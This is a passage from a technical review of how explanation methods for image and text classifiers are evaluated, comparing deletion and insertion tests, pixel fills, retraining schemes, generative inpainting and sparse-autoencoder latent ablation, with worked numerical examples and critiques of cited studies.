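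*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent pair of measures, Fid⁺ and Fid⁻, that use accuracy instead of confidence. If a classifier is right on 90% of full inputs, 40% of inputs with the highlighted parts removed, and 80% of inputs with only the highlighted parts kept, Fid⁺ is 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4) and Fid⁻ is 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8).

### The off-distribution objection

Classifiers rarely see photographs with blacked-out areas during training, so when masking pixels lowers the output, the pixels may have been important or the network may handle such pictures badly. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) masked randomly chosen pixels while leaving most of the content visible, and two image classifiers still changed their predictions. In other tests, classifiers labeled masked photographs "jigsaw puzzle"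 or "fountain".

A random control removes part of this problem, because random masks damage the input too. But it works only if the random mask looks like the heatmap's mask. One heatmap may concentrate its high scores in one region, so masking leaves one large hole, while another scatters them and leaves thousands of tiny holes. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the success of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture and tends to give scattered maps. With ordinary fills, SmoothGrad came first on every convolutional network they tested (networks whose channels apply learned filters across the picture).

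Zheng and colleagues found that completely random explanations sometimes scored better on the standard measures than explanations that matched a known correct answer.

### How the fill changes the ranking

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the fill matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on the classifier ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Across their experiments they used eleven fills:

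- two kinds of random noise;
- four single colours: black, a random colour, and the mean and median colours of the dataset;
- three fills made from the picture itself: its average colour, and its pixels shuffled either locally or across the whole image;
- two that scramble the picture's frequencies, in either magnitude or phase.

The ranking of methods under deletion changed greatly with the fill, so an experimenter could choose the fill to favour a particular method. The same happened with a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50 and somewhat less so on the transformer.

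Insertion was stable for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how far off-distribution each altered picture was by comparing the network's internal features for it with those of the nearest training picture. About 80% of the area under the insertion curves came from steps that were far off-distribution, whereas most of the area under the deletion curves came from early steps, when the picture was still close to the original photograph. Insertion starts from a blank picture, so it favours whichever explanation brings the network back to familiar input in the fewest steps. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but in a test with ten fills and twelve methods, the combined ranking still depended on the fill.

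A good fill should remove information and keep the picture close to the training distribution. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the logits fell, and found that existing fills that removed more information also pushed pictures further off-distribution. Most of the fills they checked also weren't neutral, because ResNet50V2 confidently assigned a class to a picture made entirely of fill.

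They also prove that the best method depends on the fill even in a linear model, where the output is the sum of each pixel's brightness xᵢ times a weight wᵢ. Painting a pixel black lowers the output by xᵢwᵢ. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, RISE and occlusion all rank pixels by this product, so all four are optimal for this fill. (RISE and occlusion mask parts of the picture and observe the output.) If the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, regardless of the pixel's brightness.

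Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank by wᵢ, are optimal under added noise. Their proof has the direction wrong. Adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so the order that lowers it fastest starts with the most negative weights. The general point survives this correction, as an invented example with three pixels shows:

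| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Drop in output, black | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Drop in output, mid-grey (0.5) | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average drop in output, noise added | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

With black, the best order of removal is B, A, C. With grey or added noise it is C, A, B, the exact reverse.

Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill for each network. They optimise an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while holding the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset. The resulting images looked very different across the nine networks they tried. This fill gave a better compromise than existing fills between removing information and staying close to the training distribution. However, it assumes that zero is a neutral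 activation, which is questionable for the reasons given earlier for latents, and the optimiser may not find the best image. Picard and colleagues also judge fills only by how well they remove information and stay close to the training distribution, which doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

### Retraining on masked data

Another approach is to train on masked pictures. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the experimenter masks the explanation's top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, trains a new network on the masked training pictures and measures its accuracy on the masked test pictures. If the explanation found the evidence, the new network should have little left to learn from. Many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking.

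Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this result largely to pixels with negative scores, which count against the class. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so these pixels stay in the picture. Suppose stripes appear in 80 of 100 pictures of tigers and 40 of 100 pictures of cats. An explanation gives them positive scores for "tiger" and negative scores for "cat", so the experimenter masks them in the tiger pictures and leaves them in the cat pictures. Before masking, a third of the pictures with stripes showed cats. Afterwards, all the pictures with stripes show cats, so the new network can use stripes to recognise cats.

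Part of the object itself can have a negative score even when the explanation is right, because a feature can support one class but support another more. Suppose two classes have logits of 2 and 1, so the first has a probability of 0.73. A feature that adds 1 to the first logit and 3 to the second makes them 3 and 4, and the probability of the first class falls to 0.27.

Cai and colleagues compared ROAR with the opposite procedure, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest before retraining. Each cell below gives the retrained network's accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels masked, first for ROAR, where lower is better, then for keeping, where higher is better. A random choice of pixels gives the same accuracy either way.

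| Data | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.62 | 88.93 / 94.38 | 89.30 / 97.34 | 97.02 / 98.99 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 63.34 | 74.05 / 72.58 | 84.16 / 83.45 | 79.54 / 83.86 |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 60.19 | 62.16 / 60.42 | 65.85 / 62.71 | 60.66 / 71.99 |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than random. On the digits, keeping only the tenth of the pixels with the lowest integrated-gradients scores still gave 97.02% accuracy. When the experimenters kept the highest-scoring tenth instead, every method beat random. Integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, though its lead on CIFAR10 was within the variation between runs.

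Cai and colleagues count this order as evidence for their version of the test, because theory led them to expect integrated gradients to do best. That reasoning is partly circular, because integrated gradients measure a pixel's contribution relative to a baseline value, and the experimenters filled deleted pixels with that same value. This gave the method the kind of advantage that Picard and colleagues describe. The expectation also failed on Swin, a vision transformer, where integrated gradients did about as well as random. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel out in that model. For example, for the function (x₁ − x₂)², integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

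A more basic weakness of retraining is that it measures what a new network can learn from the masked data rather than what the original network used. With 90% of the pixels masked at random, a new network still recognised 78.62% of the digits. It learned to use whatever evidence was left, including evidence that the original network may have ignored.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the image's label. If an explanation outlines a bird and the experimenter paints that region grey, the new network can learn to recognise the bird from the grey outline. Zheng and colleagues point out this leak, which other researchers had identified in 2022, and the computation needed to train a separate network for every explanation method.

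To reduce the computation to about a hundredth of what full retraining takes, Cai and colleagues also tried adjusting only the last layer of the original network, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. When only a tenth of the pixels in the digits were kept, accuracy was 96.47% with pixels chosen by integrated gradients and 32.87% with pixels chosen at random, a much wider gap than under full retraining. The experimenter still has to compute explanations for the training pictures, and the shape of the mask can still leak information.

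### Fine-tuning on random masks

F-Fidelity avoids this leak by fine-tuning the original network on inputs with parts removed at random, independently of any explanation, up to a fixed share of the input. The experimenter then tests every explanation method on the same fine-tuned network.

During the test, the experimenter removes a random portion of the highlighted parts, but never a larger share of the input than fine-tuning removed. Suppose a picture has 200 patches, an explanation highlights 50, and fine-tuning removed at most 10% of the patches, or 20. Half of the highlighted patches would be 25, so the experimenter removes only 20. Averaging the results over many random choices gives Fid⁺ for the fine-tuned network. Doing the same with the parts that the explanation ranks low gives Fid⁻.

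Zheng and colleagues tested their measure, F-Fidelity, by taking a good explanation method and adding increasing amounts of random change, so they knew how the resulting explanations should rank. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity ranked the degraded versions more accurately than earlier measures did. This is good evidence that it can detect added noise. Choosing between two different methods may be harder, because their errors needn't be random.

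Fine-tuning also changes the network. A model that has learned to cope with missing parts may rely on more of the input than the original did, so an explanation that was right about the original could get a lower score. The limit on removal is also a problem when evidence is redundant. If 50 patches all support the same answer, removing 20 may have no effect. As Basu and Chakraborty note, the method also needs access to the model's weights, which rules out models available only through an online service.

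### Replacement with adversarial values

AIM leaves the network unchanged and masks pixels by replacing them with the corresponding pixels from an adversarial copy of the input, which has small changes that make the network do badly. Hsieh and colleagues create this copy by starting with slight random noise and repeatedly moving every value in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping it within a distance ε of the original.

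They compared these fills with zeros and with interpolation, which reconstructs removed values from their neighbours. They grouped the results into six domains, such as images, sound waveforms and the frequencies in brain recordings. In all six, the method that scored best with the adversarial fill did not score best with either zeros or interpolation. Zeros and interpolation gave the same best method in four domains.

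Hsieh and colleagues report that random rankings generally produced areas closer to zero under AIM, so the fill introduced less bias. They also checked whether each fill ranked explanation methods similarly when they removed the most relevant parts first and when they removed the least relevant parts first. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and domain, against 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. On images, it led interpolation by only 5 to 4. They caution that a consistent ranking can still be biased.

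Adversarial values insert evidence for a wrong answer, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson try to avoid in latents. Such values may also favour particular explanations. In a linear model, every pixel moves by the full ε in the harmful direction, so replacing pixel i lowers the output by ε|wᵢ|. The best ranking is then by absolute gradient, whatever the pixel's brightness. Consistent with this, the methods chosen using AIM in the five domains of sound and brain recordings were all plain or smoothed gradients (in some cases absolute or squared). With the other two fills, six of the ten choices for the same domains were methods that multiply the gradient by the input or by the input's distance from a baseline.

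### Inpainting with a generative model

A generative model can replace the removed pixels with realistic content. Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, which creates pictures from text prompts, to redraw the 10% to 50% of a photograph that the explanation scores highest. The prompt names the classifier's second choice. If the classifier scored "leopard" highest and "cheetah" second, Stable Diffusion draws a cheetah in the highlighted area. The explanation gets credit only if the prediction then changes to "cheetah".

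The credit also depends on a second heatmap, which the same explanation method produces for "cheetah" after the change. The score is the fraction of this heatmap's highest-scoring pixels that lie where they should, either in the redrawn area or where the method had already found evidence for "cheetah".

Cohen and colleagues rescaled the scores to make the tests comparable, then measured the average distance between real and random explanation methods. On the classifier VGG, the distance was 0.55 with inpainting, 0.42 with blurring, 0.18 with plain deletion and 0.10 with an average colour. Inpainting also gave the largest distance on two other convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, blurring gave a slightly larger distance than inpainting, 0.59 compared with 0.57.

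Inpainting also changed the ranking, placing FullGrad or Grad-CAM above SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer. The change may correct the bias towards scattered maps, but it could also introduce a bias towards compact ones. Stable Diffusion does poorly with isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues convert every heatmap to patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A generator can also draw a convincing cheetah more easily in one large region than in many separate patches.

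In a user study, 22 people gave 656 responses to pairs of heatmaps whose ranking depended on whether deleted pixels were replaced by inpainting or by an ordinary fill. They overwhelmingly preferred the heatmap that ranked higher with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues read this as support for both faithfulness and plausibility, but people's preferences support only plausibility.

The method is slow, and it works only when the generator can draw the classifier's second choice. Stable Diffusion could draw 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes well enough for ResNet and VGG to recognise them, and 704 well enough for the transformer. The experimenters stop at 50% because a generator with more room often just adds another object.

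Picard and colleagues raise a deeper objection to generative fills. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and a faithful explanation highlights the snow. A generator that matches the fill to its surroundings will paint the snow back in, so the prediction won't change and the explanation will score badly. Asking the generator for a different class makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, since it may draw the new animal in snow too.

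### Text explanations compared with random words

Basu and Chakraborty compare an explanation with random sets of words instead of trying to find one ideal fill. They keep the top 20% of the words that the explanation ranks and replace or delete the rest. They measure how much of the model's confidence remains on a scale where the full text scores 1 and an empty text scores 0. In the film example, the empty text has a confidence of 0.50, so the two highlighted words score (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. They score 50 random sets of the same number of words in the same way. If the explanation scores higher than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

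They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 texts each. The explanations came either from the gradient or from attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. They tested each explanation with two operators. One deletes the remaining words. The other, retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label.

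Some of the win rates for attention show how much the operator can matter:

| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

How often the verdict changes with the operator depends on how the verdict is defined. Basu and Chakraborty sort explanations into categories such as "truly faithful" and "lucky tokens", and the category changed in five of six selected cases. A simpler verdict is whether the explanation beats random words more than half the time. For attention, that verdict changed in only three of all 28 combinations of model and English task, and in one of those the win rate just fell from 50.3% to 49.4%. In six other languages it changed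 in seven of 39 combinations, though in two of those the win rate under retrieval infill was exactly 50.0%. On short English texts the median gap between the operators was 1.7 percentage points, so the 44-point gap for Llama-3.2 is an outlier.

Deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of the combinations on short texts, but retrieval infill gave the higher rate for most models on long reviews. After deletion, the model receives only the highlighted words, while after retrieval infill it also receives four times as many words from other texts, some of which may express the opposite sentiment. Switching to a third operator, which replaces words with a marker for "unknown", made a far larger difference in a small test on GPT-2, where the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with the marker.

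Changing the share of words kept can also reverse which explanation method scores higher. On German texts with GPT-2, keeping the top 10% of words gave win rates of 54.5% for the gradient and 47.2% for attention. Keeping the top 50% gave 42.0% for the gradient and 66.6% for attention.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and explanation method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", but nine of the 18 were within five points of 50%, which is about the uncertainty they report for similar win rates. The clearer failures are convincing. For example, in four short film reviews, the gradient method selected a word such as "a" and none of the adjectives, and its selection scored worse than every random set under both operators.

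Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with how well the explanations matched words that people had highlighted. In three models, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their metric agreed with people's preferences, though their study used photographs rather than sentences.

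## How do latent ablation and input deletion compare on the same model?

Suppose a network computes y = f(h), where h = g(x) is the output of its earlier layers. Input deletion changes x, so its result depends on both g and f, while latent ablation changes h directly, so its result depends only on f.

Latent ablation doesn't test what activates a latent, as an invented example shows. A classifier gives a picture a score of 7 for "zebra", of which latent A contributes 3 and latent B contributes 4. The grass activates latent A, and the stripes activate latent B. According to a mistaken explanation, the stripes activate latent A, which raises the score. Removing latent A lowers the score from 7 to 4, as the explanation predicts. Deleting the stripes lowers it from 7 to 3, which also fits the explanation. The explanation passes both tests although it is wrong about what activates latent A. To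 find the mistake, the experimenter has to delete the stripes and record latent A's activation, which doesn't change.

| Claim | Input deletion | Latent ablation |
|---|---|---|
| These pixels or words affect the output | Tests it | Can't test it |
| This latent affects the output | Can't test it, because deletion changes many latents at once | Tests it |
| These pixels or words activate this latent | Tests it only if the experimenter records the latent's activation | Can't test it |

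Deleting a word from the input is an intervention, just as ablating a latent is, and the change in output that follows is just as causal. But deletion can't show which latents carried the effect. Some researchers nonetheless treat interventions on latents as the better test in general. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* criticises input perturbation for conflating correlation with causation, and uses the effects of changing features inside the model as ground truth.

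### Why the two AUCs are not comparable

Both tests produce a deletion AUC, but the two numbers are not on the same scale. Input deletion plots the model's output against the fraction of pixels removed, ending at the output for a blank image. Latent ablation plots the output against the fraction of latents removed, ending at the output when only the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't capture remains.

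Even with matching end points, the areas can differ for reasons unrelated to how accurate the explanations are. Suppose a picture has four patches, each of which adds 1 to latent 1. The output equals latent 1, and three other active latents have no effect. Deleting the patches one by one gives outputs of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an AUC of 0.50 after dividing the outputs by 4. No ranking of the patches can do better, because they all contribute equally. Removing latent 1 first gives 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and an AUC of 0.125. The first AUC is four times the second, although both explanations are fully correct.

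If a single patch activated four latents that each added 1 to the output, the two scores would swap. Comparing each explanation with its own random control doesn't solve the problem. In the first case, a random order of patches also scores 0.50, so a correct heatmap scores no better than chance. The gap between an explanation and its control depends partly on how concentrated the evidence is, and the same evidence may be concentrated in a few latents but spread over many pixels.

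### How far each kind of removal moves an embedding

A common argument for latent ablation is that it keeps activations closer to their ordinary values than masking pixels does. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) tested this on six image encoders in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*. An encoder g turns each image into a single vector, its embedding, and a formula f, such as cosine similarity, scores how similar two embeddings are. To score a latent, they subtracted its contribution aᵢvᵢ from one embedding, then from the other, and added the two drops in similarity.

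They built 2 × 2 collages from small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, birds and cars. For each encoder, they trained SAEs with only ten latents and matched each latent to one of the ten classes. Since they knew what every collage contained, they could check these matches directly. With the best settings, the activation of a single latent identified its class with an average accuracy of 90% to 99.8%, depending on the encoder and the type of SAE.

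They then removed one photograph from each collage, either by filling its quadrant or by subtracting the matching latent from the embedding. Collages suit pixel removal because each object has its own quadrant, so filling it doesn't cover anything else. The off-distribution score compares the distance from an edited embedding to its nearest original embedding with the usual distances between originals. Lower scores are better, and each number is an average over 20 runs.

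| Removal | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| Grey | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| White | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Average colour of the quadrant | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Heavy blur | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Random pixels | 1.10 | 1.71 | 1.89 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 1.22 |
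| Latent removed | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0.76 |

Latent removal had the lowest score on every encoder. Among the fills, heavy blur was the least disruptive on both DINO encoders but the most disruptive on ConvNeXt and ViT.

Roberts and colleagues also measured how far the edited embeddings, as a group, would have to move to match the distribution of the originals. Latent removal again gave the smallest distance, though sometimes by a small margin. On DINOv2, the distance was 0.29, compared with 0.36 to 0.55 for the fills. On ConvNeXt, it was 0.46, compared with 0.50 to 0.55. On DINOv3, the distances for latent removal and blur both round to 0.06.

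These results favour latent removal partly because the experimenters measured distance between embeddings, which is also where they made the latent edit. The SAE learned its directions from embeddings of similar collages, so subtracting one moves an embedding in a direction in which real embeddings already vary. A filled quadrant passes through the whole encoder, which responds to the black or noisy square as well as to the missing photograph. An edited embedding can also lie close to real ones even if no picture would produce it. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their edits would look like as pictures.

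This experiment edits an activation that feeds only into a similarity formula, so it doesn't test how later layers would respond to the edit. In the middle of a deep network, later layers could amplify a small but unusual change.

The score also depends on how much information an edit removes. An edit that removed nothing would leave every embedding in place and get the best possible score. Picard and colleagues found this trade-off among pixel fills, and it probably explains the results when Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison on fashion photographs. They either altered the 10% of pixels where a latent was most active or subtracted the latent. Averaged over the encoders, subtracting the latent scored better only when the dictionary had about 200 latents or more. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to larger dictionaries dividing the embedding into finer pieces. Each latent then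 represented less, so subtracting it removed less information, while the pixel edit still altered 10% of the picture.

A fair comparison would choose a pixel edit and a latent edit that remove equal amounts of information, and then compare the distances. Roberts and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the strength of the fills from 10% to 100%, because the full-strength fills had left the photographs unidentifiable. But they compared only distances at each strength. They measured the loss of similarity only for latent removal, which lowered the cosine similarity by 6.7% on average for collages with the same four photographs, and by 20.9% for collages with only one in common. Without the same figures for the fills, there is no way to match the edits. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* prefers ablation to other interventions because subtracting a latent has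 no strength setting.

### Recovering the similarity score

Roberts and colleagues also compared the explanations that the two kinds of removal produce. For each of 3,000 pairs of pictures, they measured how much the similarity score dropped when they removed each of 1,500 latents, then fitted a linear regression to predict the score from these drops. They did the same with the drops caused by blurring the pixels associated with each latent. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

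| Explanation | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Latent removed | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Pixels blurred | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Latent ablation's advantage on the cosine follows almost directly from how its scores are calculated. Take the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 4), with one latent on each axis. Their dot product is 6 + 4 = 10. Removing the first latent from either embedding lowers the dot product by 6, so its score, the sum of the two drops, is 12. The second latent's score is 8. The scores add up to 20, twice the dot product. Roberts and colleagues prove that this always holds when the dictionary reconstructs the embeddings perfectly. A regression that gave every latent a weight of ½ would therefore recover the dot product without error, and the cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the embeddings. Scores from blurring pixels don't have this relationship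 to the dot product, because the encoder isn't linear.

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 2,000 latents, R² for the cosine fell to −14.81 for latent removal but only to 0.66 for blurring. The regression for latent removal had nearly as many weights to fit as training pairs (2,400), which may explain the drop, although the regression for blurring had just as many weights.

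### Blurred patches and suppressed features in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compares the two methods by their effect on the classifier's output, which shows how much each kind of removal matters to a decision. The classifier, a ConvNeXt network, correctly identified the aircraft family in 92.2% of test pictures. The experimenter blurred either the single patch where a feature was most active or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, with a randomly placed block as the control. The last column shows the effect of suppressing the feature at all 49 positions, measured from the encode-decode baseline. The numbers are averages over the eight features, each tested on the 50 patches where it was most active.

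| Drop in | Patch blurred | Random patch | 3 × 3 block blurred | Random block | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct class | 0.478 | 0.080 | 4.503 | 1.074 | 0.098 |
| Margin over the next class | 0.623 | 0.110 | 4.909 | 1.106 | 0.113 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.321 | 0.060 | below 0.001 |
| Predictions changed | 1.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0% |

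Blurring the block lowered the logit 46 times as much as suppressing the feature. The study concludes that features help to find regions that matter to the classifier, but a single feature rarely decides the outcome because the evidence is spread over many features and positions. That is plausible, but the two removals differ too much in size for the ratio to prove it. Blurring a block affects every active feature at up to nine positions, while suppression affects one feature out of 8,192. Removing all the features active in the block would match the blur more closely, and the study suggests ablating groups of related features.

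The random blocks are an imperfect control. Two 3 × 3 blocks overlap if their centres are within two rows and two columns of each other. For a feature in the middle of the grid, blocks at 24 of the 48 other positions overlap the target, so the random blocks may often have blurred part of it, which would make the control too strict. But some random blocks probably showed mostly sky, where there is little to remove.

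The results for individual features are more informative than the averages:

| Feature | Logit drop, block blurred | Predictions changed, block blurred | Logit drop, feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairings under the wing | 5.846 | 54% | 0.012 |
| Landing gear and engine areas, Dash 8 | 5.644 | 24% | 0.151 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 4.765 | 38% | 0.081 |
| Wing and engine areas, Boeing 747 | 4.629 | 22% | 0.237 |
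| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 4.303 | 4% | 0.073 |
| Windows of business jets | 4.221 | 16% | 0.038 |
| Windows of airliners | 3.925 | 12% | 0.074 |
| Struts of biplanes | 2.691 | 6% | 0.121 |

The fairing feature ranks first when the experimenter blurs its region and last when he suppresses the feature itself. Blurring that region changed more than half of the predictions, so the classifier uses something there, but it hardly uses this feature. An explanation that named the feature because its region mattered would have been wrong. Across all eight features, the rank correlation between the two logit drops is −0.07. With so few features, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, but this result doesn't support using one test in place of the other.

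The experimenter chose the eight features by hand because they were easy to interpret and covered different parts of aircraft, so they may not represent the other 8,184. He tested them only on the patches where they were most active, which probably makes their effects larger than usual. The study covers only one classifier, one dataset and one layer. That layer comes just before the classifier averages over all positions, and the two tests could compare differently earlier in the network.

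### Occluded pixels and zeroed weights

Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on the image classifier Inception V3 in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*. Their method finds directions in which a layer's activations vary most, ranks them by how sensitive the output is to them, and uses clustering to split directions that mix unrelated concepts. For example, one direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs, and clustering separated the two.

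Graziani and colleagues first occluded the pixels where a concept was most active, taking the top fifth of each picture. Occluding the first concept reduced accuracy by at least 80% in nearly 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and occluding the top five did so in 962. Five regions that each cover a fifth of the picture could cover all of it, so the second result may not show that the concepts matter. They report no random control for the occlusion test, and they acknowledge that the off-distribution objection also applies to it.

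For this reason, they also removed concepts inside the layer and compared the effect with that of a random removal. To remove a concept, they set to zero the weights corresponding to the largest entries of its vector. For the first "lionfish" concept, this meant 204 of 2,048 weights.

| Accuracy | Nothing removed | Top five concepts removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 92.0% | 78.5% | 89% |
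| Validation pictures | 76.2% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

On the validation pictures, removing the concepts lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and removing random weights lowered it by 2.8, so about 6 points of the drop are specific to the concepts. This effect is much smaller than the one from occlusion, but it is better evidence because it includes a control. The ablation still didn't remove the five concepts cleanly, because zeroing a weight also removes whatever it contributes to other concepts, and part of the concept's direction remains in the smaller entries. Projecting the concept vectors out would have avoided both problems.

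### Where a latent is active and what activates it

Both the aircraft study and Graziani and colleagues chose which pixels to remove based on where a latent was active. This is reasonable only if the latent responds to what is visible there. In a vision transformer, each layer mixes information from across the image, so a latent can be active at one patch because of something shown in another.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak describe a CLIP feature that they labelled "Despair". It was most active on a patch of background floor, but when they traced the activation back to the pixels, the relevant region was a spill of pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A label based on the most active patch would have described a floor, and latent ablation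 would not have revealed the mistake, because it measures the feature's effect on the output, which is the same whatever the label.

Their method, CaFE, treats a feature's activation as the output to explain and computes an attribution score for each patch. They checked these scores with an insertion test, measuring the feature's activation instead of the network's output. This test covers only g, the half of the network that latent ablation leaves out. In all three layers they report curves for, restoring patches in order of attribution score recovered the activation faster than restoring them in order of the feature's own activation. The improvement was modest for features that were active in the same place as the input that caused them. The best attribution method was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

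Han and colleagues omit deletion results because, for every method, removing the selected patches immediately reduced the activation to zero. One of these methods ranked patches by activation, so the patch where a feature is active does matter to that feature. The insertion test shows only that this patch often isn't enough to activate the feature without the others.

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how common such features are. In layer 22, about 14% were active in places that didn't match the region responsible, the highest share of any layer. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and occurred only at the summary token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. The counts depend on subjective judgements, as they acknowledge, and on the attribution method finding the right region. But the counts suggest that an experimenter who blurs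 the patch where a late feature is active will sometimes blur the wrong part of the picture.

The aircraft classifier shows signs of the same problem, although it isn't a transformer. Blurring the patch where a feature was most active lowered the feature's activation there by 0.310 on average. Blurring the 3 × 3 block lowered it by 1.578, about five times as much, so the surroundings supplied much of the activation. Blurring a random block lowered it by 0.286, almost as much as blurring the patch itself, though overlap with the target may explain some of this drop.

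### High insertion scores through different channels

When a picture is masked to leave only the pixels a heatmap highlights, the model may recover its original prediction through internal features that had no part in the prediction for the full picture. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) calls this pathway rerouting. Insertion tests can't detect rerouting because they record only the output.

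To show that it can happen, they built heatmaps to score as well as possible on insertion. Their method adjusts a series of nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the picture, so that each masked picture raises the class score as much as possible. The heatmap is the average of the masks.

They then used latent ablation to check these heatmaps. For each full picture, they zeroed channels in the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the predicted class, until that probability had halved. They kept those channels at zero and repeated the insertion test. The surviving share is the insertion AUC after ablation divided by the AUC before it, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.24 gives a share of 0.40. A high share means that predictions on the masked pictures don't depend on the channels that supported the original prediction.

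Each cell below gives the result for VGG16, then for ResNet50, on 3,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Heatmap | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Share of insertion AUC that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.102 / 0.139 | 0.388 / 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.103 / 0.125 | 0.357 / 0.382 |
| Optimised masks | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 0.793 / 0.822 |
| Optimised masks, with filter | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 0.360 / 0.422 |

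The optimised masks had by far the highest insertion scores, and they kept about 80% of those scores when Zhang and McMillan removed the channels. Grad-CAM, RISE and the other established methods in the main comparison kept between 36% and 46%. That range is about what one would expect if the model used the same channels for the masked pictures as for the full one, because Zhang and McMillan removed channels until the full picture kept only half of its probability. Removing an equal number of random channels from VGG16 left the insertion scores almost unchanged.

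They confirmed the problem by running the same optimisation on an entirely black picture for each of 999 classes, so the masks could only mix black with a plain colour. Across six networks, the network predicted the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of cases. The picture contained no evidence for any class, so the masks must have created patterns that the network recognised.

The last row of the table shows the results of their remedy, a filter that blocks any update that would push an internal activation further from its value on the full picture while the masks are being adjusted. The filter lowered the insertion scores, but they stayed above those of the established methods. It also brought the surviving share back to the ordinary range and, in most of the networks, reduced the success rate on black pictures to 0.1%.

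The established heatmaps did not show rerouting, so the experiment proves that insertion scores can mislead, but not that they often do. The risk is greatest for methods tuned to the insertion score. A deletion test would also have given reason to doubt the optimised masks, which had the worst deletion AUC of all the methods on both networks.

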